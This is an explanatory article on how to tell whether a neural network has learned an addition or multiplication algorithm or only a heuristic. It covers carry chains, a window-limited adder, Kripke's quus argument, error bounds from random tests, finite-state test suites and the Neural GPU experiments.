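# How to tell whether a neural network has learned an arithmetic algorithm or a heuristic that mimics it

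## Algorithms, heuristics and lookup in arithmetic

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the weights by running the network on one example after another and adjusting them slightly each time to make the right answer more probable. Researchers have trained networks to add and multiply whole numbers, and some answer every problem in a test correctly. A perfect score does not show how a network reached its answers, because different processes can produce right answers.

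An *algorithm* is a finite procedure, such as column addition, that gives the right answer for every input, given enough time and memory. A *heuristic* is a rule that gives the right answer for many inputs, or for inputs of a certain range or kind, but fails on others. *Lookup* means retrieving a stored answer instead of computing it, as people do when they have memorized that 7 × 8 is 56.

Heuristics inside a network can look unlike human rules of thumb. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined several large language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In one model, a neuron (a single unit of the network) becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more probable. For 226 − 68, it favours the right answer, 158, but also 159. Other neurons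 respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and the combined effect of many such neurons usually singles out one answer. The paper concluded that these models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

The definition of an algorithm is demanding because it covers every input. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, call the ability to handle inputs of arbitrary size an essential property of algorithms. No physical device has that ability, because its memory is finite, so the definition is about what the procedure would do with enough time and memory.

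### Training and testing a network on sums

Most recent work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens* (short pieces of text) and gives a probability for each possible next token. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, with about 10.6 million weights, on a million written sums such as 349+102+382+907=1740. Each digit and sign was a separate token. The network receives each token as an arbitrary code, so it has to learn even that 7 comes after 6 from the examples.

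The network produces the answer one token at a time. After the equals sign, it outputs probabilities for the first digit, the program picks a digit and appends it to the text, and the network runs again for the second. In ordinary notation, the network must therefore produce the highest digit first, even though that digit can depend on carries that start at the far right. Some researchers avoid this by reversing the answers in the training data, so that 1740 becomes 0471. Large language models also often use tokens that contain several digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. When two numbers have different lengths, their tokens can then cover different columns.

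The usual scoring rule is *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Scoring each digit separately gives partial credit, so a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit scores 90% instead of zero. Graders also have to decide what counts as the answer. Bie and colleagues accepted "1,234" for 1234 but rejected "1 234", and they also accepted a response that gave the right number and then a wrong one.

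Researchers use a *held-out test*, made up of problems they kept out of training, to expose lookup. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a pure lookup table for addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The table holds the answers to 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It can only guess on the other 8,939, and random guessing is right about 0.9% of the time. The paper also shows how an analysis can hide this failure. When the researchers averaged the table's outputs over all pairs with the same sum, its accuracy rose to 100%, because the averaging had done the addition.

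Passing a held-out test does not prove that a model has learned an arithmetic algorithm. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model has to relearn addition from 57 sums, with 24 others held out. The manual concludes that the model has relearned arithmetic if the held-out sums recover too, and that it has relearned those 57 answers if only they recover. The second inference is sound, but the first goes too far because a heuristic that fits the 57 sums may well fit the other 24.

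A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, which include the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Using the same training recipe with another seed gives a different network, sometimes a noticeably worse one, so a finding about one network may not hold for the recipe in general. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), three seeds of one recipe for multiplication reached 89%, 80% and 78% exact match on held-out problems.

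### Schoolbook addition and its carries

Schoolbook addition writes one number under the other, aligned at the right, and goes through the columns from right to left. If a column holds the digits a and b, and the carry coming into it is c, then

- the digit to write is (a + b + c) mod 10, the remainder after division by 10;
- the carry to pass on is 1 if a + b + c is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

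The first column has no incoming carry. Since a column can add up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, the carry never exceeds 1, and the only thing to remember between columns is whether there is a carry. Computer scientists describe such a process as a *finite-state transducer*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads and writes symbols one at a time. Two states, carry and no carry, are enough to add two numbers of any length.

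If the two digits in a column sum to 10 or more, the column produces a carry whether or not it receives one. If they sum to 8 or less, any incoming carry stops there. If they sum to exactly 9, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, and it is called a *propagating column*. (In binary, the digits of a propagating column sum to 1.) A *carry chain* is a run of neighbouring columns through which one carry travels. Carry chains make addition hard to mimic with a heuristic, because a digit at the far left can depend on a digit at the far right.

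Multiplication needs more memory. To multiply a long number by 7, one goes through its digits from the right and carries at most 6, because 7 × 9 + 6 is 69. The method therefore needs seven states, one for each carry from 0 to 6. *Complexity of Linear Subsequences of k-Automatic Sequences* (2025) gives the general rule that a machine with n states can check multiplication by a fixed number n, so the number of states this method needs grows with the multiplier. When both numbers are long, each column of the answer adds up many products of digits, and the carries reached 30 in the training data of *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*.

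A machine with a fixed number of states cannot multiply arbitrarily long numbers column by column. Suppose it reads two copies of 10^m from the right. Their product is a 1 followed by 2m zeros, so the machine reads both 1s in the same column, reads only zeros after that, and must write its own 1 exactly m columns later. If it has S states, then among any S + 1 values of m, at least two leave it in the same state after it reads the 1s. It will then write its 1 after the same number of columns in both cases, and one of the answers will be wrong. Muller (1994), in *Some Characterizations of Functions Computable in On-Line Arithmetic*, proved the corresponding result for machines that receive the highest digit first. A multiplication algorithm therefore needs working memory that grows with the numbers.

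### An adder with a limited window

A simple faulty procedure, called here the *window-limited adder*, illustrates the difference between an algorithm and a heuristic. It adds the digits of each column correctly but works out the incoming carry from only the k columns to the right. It takes the carry from the nearest of these columns that is not propagating. If all k columns are propagating, it assumes that no carry comes in.

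With k = 2, the adder correctly computes 2748 + 1655 = 4403, even though one carry travels through a column. From right to left, the columns sum to 13, 9, 13 and 3. The ones digit is 3. The ones column produces a carry, so the tens digit is 0, from 9 + 1. For the hundreds, the nearest column to the right sums to 9 and is propagating, but the column beyond it is inside the window and produces a carry, so 13 + 1 gives the digit 4. The hundreds column produces a carry for the thousands, where 3 + 1 gives 4.

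Now take 9999 + 1:

| Column | Sum of its digits | Sums in the window, nearest first | Carry used | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9, 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9, 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 0 | 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The adder returns 9000. It gets a sum wrong exactly when a carry has to pass through k or more propagating columns in a row. With random digits, only one column in ten is propagating, so random tests contain few such sums, and widening the window makes them rarer still. The adder is never wrong on numbers of k digits or fewer, because they are too short to contain a column that produces a carry followed by k propagating columns.

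Something close to this adder may exist in real models. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that three language models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion weights, looked only one column ahead. When that column sums to 9, their rule guesses at random whether to carry, whereas the window-limited adder assumes no carry. For 147 + 293, the tens column sums to 13, so the first digit, 4, is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, and the rule picks 3 or 4 at random. The paper predicts that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally common. Ten of the hundred digit pairs sum to 9, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Without a worked example in the prompt, two of the models scored 97.1% and 94.6%, so their agreement with the paper's figure is weaker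 evidence than it appears. Stronger evidence is that the errors fell mostly on additions where the column ahead summed to 9.

### Four explanations of a good score

A network that scores 99% on an addition test may have stored the answers. If so, it should do well on the problems it was trained on and no better than guessing on the rest. A network might store the sums of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, but it could not handle all of the roughly 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers by lookup alone. An algorithm can still use lookup for small steps, as schoolbook addition does with its table of the hundred sums of two digits.

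A heuristic can also do well on new problems if they resemble the old ones. But if a network is using a particular heuristic, we can predict what kind of input it will get wrong, and often which wrong digits it will give. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) credited a child with a "bug", a faulty version of the correct subtraction procedure, only if it reproduced the child's answers on an entire test, including the wrong digits. Answering 9000 to 9999 + 1 would be evidence of this kind for a heuristic that works out each carry from only the two columns to the right.

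Other procedures are correct only for a restricted class of inputs. The adding circuit in an ordinary processor works on numbers of 64 binary digits. It makes no errors within that range, however long the carry chain, but fails as soon as the numbers exceed it. Such a procedure counts as a heuristic when judged against all numbers, but it deserves separate treatment because its boundary is sharp and it is always correct within that boundary. A test can easily confuse this kind of procedure with an ordinary heuristic. The window-limited adder with k = 20, for example, is exact on all numbers of up to 20 digits, so a test confined to those numbers could not reveal the window.

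Finally, the network may run a correct procedure and occasionally slip. Brown and VanLehn used the word "slips" for children's unsystematic errors, which no bug reproduces. If each column goes wrong independently with probability p, a sum with n columns is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, that is 98% at 20 columns and 90% at 100. Accuracy then declines smoothly with length, and the errors occur in different places on similar problems. Repeating a problem can be informative if the network draws digits at random according to their probabilities, because it may get the sum right the second time. A network that always outputs its most probable digit will repeat its mistakes exactly, whatever caused them.

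Slips and heuristics are hardest to tell apart when the slips happen mainly at carries, because long carry chains then fail more often under both explanations. The shape of the decline helps to separate them. If a carry fails to pass a column 5% of the time, it gets through two columns in 90% of cases, four in 81% and ten in 60%, so accuracy falls gradually. A heuristic that uses a window of two columns is always right when the carry passes through one propagating column and always wrong when it passes through two or more.

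Real networks may combine these mechanisms. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, treats carries and answer digits as known intermediate steps to search for inside a model, but explicitly allows that heuristics may work alongside an algorithm. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers choose test problems on which they would produce different results, or examine and alter the network's internal activity.

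### Correct procedures that differ from the schoolbook

A network may be running an algorithm for addition even if its steps differ from the method taught in school. An algorithm's steps give the right answer for every input, so showing that the network is not running one requires at least one sum that its procedure would get wrong even if carried out correctly.

*Parallel Prefix Computation* (Ladner and Fischer, 1980) gives a correct method of addition that looks strange. It first labels every column by whether it generates a carry, propagates one or does neither. Then it merges neighbouring columns into blocks. A block generates a carry if its left part does, or if its left part propagates and its right part generates. It propagates only if both parts do. In 9999 + 1, the thousands and hundreds together propagate, while the tens and ones together generate, so the four columns as a whole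 generate a carry and the answer begins with 1. Four columns take two rounds of merging, eight take three and 1,024 take ten, because all the merges in a round happen at the same time. The method is correct for every pair of numbers, although it never passes a carry from column to column, right to left. A researcher who found no such carry in a network therefore could not conclude that the network lacked an algorithm.

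Zhao and colleagues found that their transformers learned the highest digit of a sum first and then the lower ones in turn, the reverse of the order in which schoolbook addition produces them. Writing the answers backwards in the training data did not change this. They attribute the order to the statistics of the examples. In random sums, the first digit of an input number gives some information about the first digit of the answer, while the lower digits of the answer look random until the carries are taken into account. The result is good evidence that the transformers did not learn the digits in the schoolbook order, but it does not show what procedure the finished network runs or whether that procedure would work for every sum.

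## What a finite set of correct answers can prove

How much a perfect score proves depends on how the tester chose the sums, and on what the tester already knows about the network.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, *quus*:

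- x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5 in all other cases.

Kripke agreed that the suggestion is wild, but every sum the person has done fits quus as well as plus. Infinitely many other functions fit too, since you can change addition's value for any pair of numbers the person has not yet added. The window-limited adder, which agrees with addition until a carry has to travel too far, is a less contrived example.

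Kripke was asking about meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, his sceptic argues that even if a person knew their own mind and past behaviour perfectly, nothing in that knowledge would make it true that they meant plus. A researcher studying a network has a narrower problem. If the network always outputs its most probable digit, its weights determine its answer to 68 + 57, whatever anyone means by "+", and running it once reveals that answer. Only part of the sceptic's argument still applies, namely that no finite list of such answers determines all the others.

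One response is to guess the simplest rule that fits the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version of this from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. This makes quus a poor guess about a person, but the argument helps less with a network, because a rule that is simple to write down may be hard for a network to learn. The language models that Baeumel and colleagues studied seemed to look one or two columns to the right, which could well be easier to learn than passing a carry over any distance.

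### The argument applied to language models

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's challenge to models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. They argue that a good score on held-out problems, or on a finite set of harder ones, does not show that a model has acquired the rule.

To illustrate this, they trained six small open language models on addition, the largest with seven billion weights. Each model saw 50,000 random sums with numbers up to a certain length. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 new sums of those lengths, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer. They scored by exact match and averaged over three seeds. Besides ordinary text training, they tried several ways of helping the models:

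- a *column decoder*, which feeds the digits in by column and produces the answer lowest digit first;
- *auxiliary training*, which keeps the text but adds a numerical code for each number and trains the model to represent things such as columns and carries;
- *Abacus labels*, which tell the model which column each digit belongs to.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
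|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, text only | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, text only | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, auxiliary training | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, text only | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
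| Lucie-7B, auxiliary training | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The text-trained model, Lucie-7B, scored 98.6% at trained lengths but 2.3% on sums with 33 or 34 digits. If it had run a correct procedure and each column had gone wrong with the same small probability, it would have scored about 98% on 34-digit sums. So it was not running an addition algorithm with occasional errors.

Barman and colleagues point out that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the number and applying the procedure to it, so the collapse does not show which one failed. Their Abacus result suggests that representation matters a good deal, because the labels raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34.2% even though they contain no information about carrying.

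In another experiment, they gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, a column-by-column procedure and switched off its extended reasoning. They asked it to write the digits still to add, the carry and the answer so far at every step, and then to give the sum. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of those 90. For 55900 + 40560, it recorded a 0 as the answer digit at every step and ended in a state that would give 100000, but then wrote the correct sum, 96460. Across all lengths, its carries were right 49.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. Its correct answers must have come largely from some process other than the written steps, but the answers alone are not enough to determine whether that process was an algorithm or a heuristic.

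One objection that Barman and colleagues consider is that a trained model has a disposition to answer in a certain way even in contexts it has never met, and that this disposition might be the rule. They reply that the same doubt applies to the disposition, and ask how anyone knows that it is a disposition to add rather than to quadd. This is a good reply to an observer who sees only the model's answers, but a weaker one to a researcher who can examine the weights, because the weights contain the disposition.

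Another objection appeals to *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in a network's design or training favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well. They answer that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but that this does not make them able to follow rules. This answer goes too far. Kripke's point is that the examples do not force a network to learn addition, which does not imply that training will fail to lead it there. Their own Abacus labels are an inductive bias that moved a model some of the way towards addition.

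Kripke's own solution was that a community's practice of correcting its members determines what counts as following a rule correctly. Barman and colleagues accept this for people, but note that a model is tested only against a fixed set of past judgments. They add that a shared practice can determine which answer is correct without showing how that answer was produced.

### Error-free random tests

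A tester who draws the sums at random can learn something about sums that are not in the test. Suppose a network gets a fraction p of some population of sums wrong. The chance that it gets N independently drawn sums all right is (1 − p)^N. To find the error rate at which this chance is only 5%, set

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/N. If the true error rate were higher than 3/N, a test without errors would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

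After 10,000 sums without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03%, or about one sum in 3,300, with 95% confidence. One of the models that Barman and colleagues trained, OPT-125M with the column decoder, made no errors at trained lengths. Each of its three training runs was tested on 2,000 such sums, so each has an error rate of at most 0.15% with 95% confidence. On numbers three or four digits longer, the same model got 98.5% of sums wrong. The 0.15% limit is consistent with this because it applies only to the population from which the tester drew the sums, in this case sums at trained lengths.

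Test populations with similar descriptions can differ greatly. If a tester picks whole numbers below 10^100, all equally likely, nine out of ten will have exactly 100 digits and only one in a million will have 94 digits or fewer, so the test gives almost no evidence about short numbers. A tester who first picks a length from 1 to 100, and then the digits, will cover short numbers well. Neither tester is likely ever to draw 99...9 + 1 with a hundred nines.

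The formula also assumes that the tester did not use the test to choose the network. If a researcher trains 20 networks, each with an error rate of 3/N, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets all N sums right. Reporting that network's perfect score as if no others had been trained would make the network look more accurate than it is. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of random sums avoids the problem.

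### How rarely random sums need a long carry

For addition, we can calculate how often a random test will include a difficult sum. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of decimal digits, 45 generate a carry, 10 propagate one and 45 do neither. According to *Combinatorics of balanced carries* (2013), two random digits in base b generate a carry with probability 1/2 − 1/(2b), which is 0.45 in decimal and 0.25 in binary. They propagate a carry with probability 1/b.

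Let c be the chance that a carry enters a column far from the right-hand end. That happens if the column before it generates a carry, or if that column propagates and itself receives one:

c = 0.45 + 0.1c, so c = 0.5.

The answer is one half in every base. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) credits the binary case to the mathematician John Holte, who studied carries as a chain of random events, each depending only on the one before.

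The window-limited adder uses the wrong carry in a column when all k columns to the right propagate and a carry enters at the far end. The probability of this is 0.5 × 10^-k per column. For k = 6 and 100-digit numbers, multiplying by 100 columns gives roughly one failure in 20,000 sums. That slightly overstates the rate, because a long carry chain can cause errors in several columns of the same sum. To count each chain once, we can count the places where a column that generates a carry could be followed by k columns that propagate it. There are 100 − k such places, each with probability 0.45 × 10^-k, which gives one failure in about 24,000 sums for k = 6.

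| Window k | Wrong answers among random 100-digit sums | Chance of passing 10,000 random sums | Random sums needed for a 95% chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 230 | practically zero | 690 |
| 6 | 1 in 24,000 | 66% | 71,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 2.4 million | 99.6% | 7.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 250 million | 99.996% | 740 million |

An adder that looks only six columns back will therefore pass a test of 10,000 random 100-digit sums about two-thirds of the time. Each additional column in the window makes errors about ten times rarer. Random tests are much more demanding in binary, where half of all columns propagate. An adder with the same six-column window would get about 31% of random 100-digit binary sums wrong.

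A tester who suspects that a network computes each digit from a limited window of columns can check directly by adding 1 to a number made of a hundred nines, which exposes any window of up to 99 columns. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reports this weakness in a trained network that added long random numbers almost perfectly but failed on long carries.

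Correctly answering 99...9 + 1 would not prove that a network handles carries in general. The network might have a special rule for rows of nines and fail when the carry has to pass through columns such as 4 + 5 or 2 + 7. Chosen sums are good at ruling out faults the tester has thought of, but they can miss others.

### When finite testing is enough

A tester who knows a limit on the network's memory can rule out every fault with a finite test. Suppose a network adds binary numbers as a finite-state transducer. It reads one column at a time from the right, and the numbers have an extra column of zeros on the left so that it can write the last carry. There are four possible columns: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1. A correct adder needs two states. Suppose the tester doesn't know how the network works but knows that it has at most m = 10 states.

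Any difference between the network, which has ten states, and a correct adder, which has two, shows up within eleven columns. To prove this, we sort all twelve states into groups, where two states share a group if they give the same output for every one-column input. We then sort them again using two-column inputs, then three, and so on. Longer inputs can only split groups. If adding a column splits nothing, adding more won't either, because the first column of any longer input takes two states that share a group to two states that also share one. Every added column therefore splits at least one group until the splitting stops for good, and twelve states allow at most eleven splits.

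There are 4^11 = 4,194,304 inputs of eleven columns. If the network gets all of them right, that proves it adds binary numbers of every length correctly. The proof requires no knowledge of the inside of the network except the limit on its states.

The window-limited adder shows that eleven columns are necessary. With a window of k columns, it can run on k + 1 states, one for "no carry" and k to count the columns a carry has already passed through. Ten states are therefore enough for a window of nine. This adder first goes wrong in the eleventh column, after one column that generates a carry and nine that propagate it, so it would pass every test of ten columns.

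Engineers use the same reasoning to check hardware and software from the outside. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) traces the idea to Moore and Hennie, and credits Vasilevskii and Chow with independently finding much smaller sets of tests. As *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) puts it, two machines that pass such a test give equal outputs on infinitely many inputs. Their method, known as the W-method, combines three ingredients, which *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) sets out in a formula. For the binary adder they are

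- a short input that leads to each state of the correct adder: nothing at all for "no carry", and the column 1 + 1 for "carry";
- every sequence of up to nine columns, one more than the eight extra states that the network might have;
- an input that tells the correct adder's states apart: the column 0 + 0, for which it writes 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there is not.

The longest sequences contain all the shorter ones, so 2 × 4^9 = 524,288 tests suffice, an eighth of the original number. The number still grows just as fast, however. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that the size of such tests is exponential in the number of extra states. With m = 30, the binary test would need about 6 × 10^17 sums. Decimal has 100 possible columns instead of four, so even m = 10 would require 2 × 10^18 sums.

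A neural network seldom has a limit anywhere near that small. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed set of numbers as its memory. If it stores 100 numbers of 16 bits each, it could have as many as 2^1600 states, so the test would be finite but far too long for anyone to run. A transformer has no fixed limit, because it can look back at every earlier token, and its memory therefore grows with the input. It also usually reads the whole problem before writing the answer, highest digit first, instead of writing one digit as it reads each column.

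### Test lengths for transformers

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove a similar guarantee that fits transformers better. It covers transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and receive no information about the position of each token. If two such transformers agree on all inputs up to a certain length C, they agree on all inputs. The paper gives two formulas for C, one exponential in the width of the transformer's attention heads (the parts that use information from earlier tokens) and the other exponential in the number of layers and symbols. It also shows that this method cannot bring C below a length proportional to the number of values the arithmetic can represent, which is up to 65,536 for 16-bit numbers. There are far too many inputs of such a length to test them all.

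Transformers of this kind also cannot do schoolbook addition on numbers of arbitrary length. Their internal state never returns to a value it has left, so it can change only a limited number of times. In a long enough sum, the carry can switch on and off more times than that.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) covers more capable transformers, whose attention becomes more precise as inputs get longer. It proves that for such transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a test length that is always sufficient from a limit on the transformer's size.

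The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, we can construct a transformer that accepts a string only if the number of times each symbol occurs in it solves the equation. If the equation has no solution, the transformer rejects every string. If we could calculate a sufficient test length, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by trying every string up to that length. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, so no algorithm can calculate the test length either. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows more generally that we can calculate a sufficient test length for a class of programs exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class are equivalent.

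These theorems rule out a general method of testing, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular network is correct by examining how it works.

### Learning from examples alone

Training faces a related limit. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees the values of an unknown function one after another and proposes a program for the function after each one. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes it, even if it cannot tell that it has done so. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites two of Gold's theorems, which show that no algorithm can succeed in this way for every computable function, even if it chooses the inputs.

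The reason is similar to the one behind quus. Suppose the learner has received some values and output a program. The values could continue with all zeros or all ones. One program cannot be right in both cases, so the learner must eventually switch programs in at least one of them. If we follow that continuation until the learner switches, and keep repeating the process from there, we get a computable function on which the learner never stops switching programs.

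Gold's theorem applies to learners that must handle every computable function, so it does not prevent a network from learning addition. A learner that knows the function is computed by some finite-state transducer can list all transducers from the smallest up and always choose the first one that fits the examples so far. If it is shown the answer for every possible input in turn, it will settle on a correct transducer, but without a limit on the number of states it cannot tell when it has done so. Richer training data can also help. Papazov and colleagues trained their networks on records of each step of a calculation instead of on answers alone.

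Testing a network for addition is easier than Gold's problem because the tester knows the right answers. The tester can begin with the verdict "this network always adds correctly" and withdraw it at the first error. If the tester works through all possible sums, this verdict changes at most once and is eventually right. Barman and colleagues discuss this strategy and object that it assumes words keep the same meaning throughout the tests, which Kripke's sceptic denies. This objection matters little for a network with fixed weights, because the network computes the same function throughout. But if the network does always add correctly, no finite number of passed tests will prove it.

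## The Neural GPU: curriculum training, longer numbers and long carries

In 2015 Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a network designed to learn procedures such as addition and multiplication from examples. After training on numbers of up to 20 binary digits (bits), it made no errors in their tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. A year later, Price and colleagues found that Neural GPUs fail on sums with long carries. The results differ largely because the two groups chose different test problems.

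### A network that takes more steps on longer inputs

The Neural GPU works on a grid with one row for each symbol of the input. In Kaiser and Sutskever's experiments, the grid was four cells wide and each cell held 24 numbers. To add 5 and 14, the network receives their binary digits with the lowest first, as 1010+0111, and puts a code for each symbol into the first column of the grid. All other cells start at zero.

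The network then updates all the cells at the same time. It computes the new contents of each cell from the cell itself and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere in the grid. This kind of operation is a *convolution*. Each number in a cell changes according to

new value = u × old value + (1 − u) × proposed value.

The network uses nearby cells to calculate the proposed value and u, a number between 0 and 1. Each cell keeps its old value when u is 1 and takes the proposed value when u is 0.

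For an input of n symbols, the network performs n steps of two updates each and then reads the answer from the first column. Two 20-bit numbers and the operator between them make 41 symbols, so the network takes 41 steps. For two 2,000-bit numbers, it takes 4,001 steps. The network has about 30,000 weights regardless of input length, so researchers can train it on short numbers and run it unchanged on long ones.

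The extra steps matter for carrying. Each update can move information by at least one row, so in n steps the network can move it at least 2n rows, about four times the number of columns in the sum. That is enough to bring the two numbers together and then pass a carry from one end to the other. Kaiser and Sutskever also compare the network to a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule, which can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. The design therefore seems to allow correct algorithms for both addition and multiplication, so if a trained Neural GPU drops long carries, the reason is probably what it learned.

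### No errors at 2,000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on 10,000 random problems of each length up to 20 bits. They used a *curriculum*, which orders training from easier problems to harder ones. For example, the network moved from 6-bit to 7-bit numbers only after it got more than about 90% of the 6-bit answers completely right, though they varied the exact threshold. One in five batches had a random length between 1 and 20 bits, so the network also trained on some long numbers early and continued to train on short ones.

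The Neural GPU learned more easily when it started with six sets of weights, which it used in turn. As the curriculum advanced, training pulled the six sets closer together until a single set remained. Without this technique, the network had trouble fitting even the training problems for multiplication.

The trained Neural GPU scored 100% by exact match on addition and multiplication at every length tested. Technical limits kept the tests from going much beyond 2,000 bits. Two other networks did far worse on addition. A recurrent network with attention got 73% of 25-bit sums right and none at 100 bits, while another with a stack for memory got 88% right at 100 bits and none at 200.

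These results come from the best of many training runs. Kaiser and Sutskever tried all 729 combinations of three values for each of six settings, using a different seed for each. Many of the resulting networks could handle 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked without error at 2,000. In *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran 7,290 trials in which they trained Neural GPUs to multiply 20-bit numbers and tested them on 200-bit ones. Only 28 networks had an error rate below 1%. Adding random noise to the weight adjustments during training raised this to 58.

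Picking the best of 729 runs is a reasonable way to find out whether this kind of training can ever produce a network that works on long numbers, but it gives little information about what a single run will produce. The best network's score is also hard to convert into an upper limit on its error rate, because Kaiser and Sutskever may have used the test to help choose the network and do not report how many problems it contained.

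Even a large random test at this length could miss a serious fault. A window-limited binary adder with a 20-column window would get about one in 2,100 random 2,000-bit sums wrong, so it would pass a test of 1,000 sums 62% of the time.

### Decimal multiplication by way of base 4

The original Neural GPU did not learn to multiply long decimal numbers. Price and colleagues succeeded by making the network larger and by using a curriculum of number bases as well as lengths. The network first learned to multiply in binary, then in another base, and finally in decimal. They graded each combination as follows, where the number of filters is the count of numbers stored in each cell:

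| Bases in training, in order | 128 filters | 256 filters | 512 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
| 2, 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, 5, 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
| 2, 4, 10 | Works | Works | Works |

The smallest network failed to learn to multiply long decimal numbers when it trained on decimal numbers alone, but it succeeded when it trained on bases 2 and 4 first. It was therefore large enough for the task, but ordinary training did not find weights that worked.

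When trained on decimal multiplication without a curriculum, the largest network got every training problem right but failed on longer numbers, as we would expect if it relied on lookup or a heuristic.

Price and colleagues do not explain why base 4 worked better than base 5 as an intermediate step. It may be because a base-4 digit is a pair of bits, so a network that has learned binary multiplication can reuse more of what it learned. Base 5 is closer to decimal in that 5 divides 10, but that seems to have helped less.

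An experiment on multiplying three binary numbers shows even more directly how the order of training affects the result. Networks trained only on this task could not learn even the training problems. Networks that learned to multiply two numbers before moving on to three did learn the training problems, but got every longer test problem wrong. When the number of factors varied at random across training problems, the networks again had a low training error, but also got some of the longer problems right. Low training error was therefore not enough to tell which of these two solutions a network had found.

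### Where the carries stopped

Price and colleagues' networks got more than 99% of random 100-digit additions right by exact match. The researchers then used *structured inputs*, problems chosen for their pattern, to test how far a carry could travel. The networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns in binary, and most stopped working reliably after six in decimal. Random tests had not revealed this because such long carries hardly ever occur in them.

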